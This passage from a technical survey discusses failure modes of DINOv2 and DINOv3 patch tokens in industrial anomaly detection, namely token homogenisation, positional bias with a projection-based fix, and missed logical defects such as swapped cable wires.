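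Long self-distillation runs can also make patches more alike, which shrinks the differences a monitor relies on. If we add (3, 3) to every token in the original metal plate example, the scratch's score falls from 0.40 to 0.0045 and the plain patch's from 0.04 to 0.0012. The scratch still scores higher, but a threshold of 0.1 would miss it, and a little noise could reverse their order. Subtracting the average normal token before comparing would undo this change but would not restore local detail that the tokens had lost. Siméoni and colleagues measured the decline on segmentation and other dense tasks, so its effect on anomaly detection is also inferred.

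Image-level information can make patches from the same image similar to each other but not to patches from other images. When Vanyan and colleagues searched for matches to altered satellite patches, most of the patches they retrieved came from the same image, which they suggest is because the tokens carry image-level information. A memory bank is always built from other images, so a change in lighting or background could raise the score of every patch. Zhai and colleagues show a related failure, in which a change in exposure made a defect on a candle hard to detect.

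### Position mixed into content

If tokens encode position strongly, a normal part may look unusual because it has moved, and a defect may match a normal patch from the same place. *AutoRASOR* (2026), a system for operating electron microscopes, shows this positional bias in DINOv3. Its images are textures in which position should not matter, but tokens near the edge resembled other edge tokens, and central tokens resembled other central ones. The effect was stronger in later layers.

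*INSID3* (2026) found a much weaker bias in DINOv2. It also proposes a correction, which *DINO-KNN* uses. Like Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues' method, it uses noise to find the directions that encode position. Run an image of random noise through the encoder, put the first few directions in which its patch tokens vary most in the columns of a matrix $B$, and remove them from every token:

$$\tilde z = \frac{(I - BB^\top)\,z}{\lVert (I - BB^\top)\,z \rVert}$$

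If position were stored entirely in the third coordinate, the correction would set that coordinate to zero and rescale the rest to length one. It substantially improved the matching of points between images for DINOv3, but by at most 0.3 points for DINOv2.

These studies measured the bias in similarities and point matching, but they did not test whether it causes missed defects. The bias might partly explain why DINOv3 does no better than DINOv2 in some anomaly detectors. Removing positional information could also make it harder to detect defects that depend on position, such as a component mounted in the wrong place.

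### Defects that no single patch shows

Tests show that region monitors can miss defects of arrangement. One defect in MVTec-AD is a cable with two blue wires where there should be three wires of different colours. Every patch shows a normal piece of wire, and Damm and colleagues' detector scored 50.2% on these images, no better than guessing. *Flownomaly* produced an empty map for the same kind of defect. It also failed to detect a missing component on a circuit board, because the exposed background looked like background in the normal images. *TMUAD*'s patch bank, using both encoders, scored only 78.9% on MVTec LOCO, a benchmark that includes logical errors like these.

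The CLS token or the registers may contain information about the swapped wire, but a monitor that compares only patch tokens doesn't use them. This explanation is an inference, and the encoder may not represent the swapped wire in any token. A simple first test would be to store CLS tokens from normal cables and score those from defective cables against them. Even if this worked, the score would not show where the defect was.

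Dinomaly2 brings image-level information into the patch scores by subtracting the CLS token from every patch token. A patch's score can then depend on the scene, so a pedestrian can count as normal on a pavement but unusual on a motorway. On VisA, another industrial benchmark, this change alone raised image-level AUROC from 96.2% to 97.4% and PRO from 93.4% to 94.9%. The change was meant to let one detector cover many products, and the results don't show whether it helps with swapped wires.
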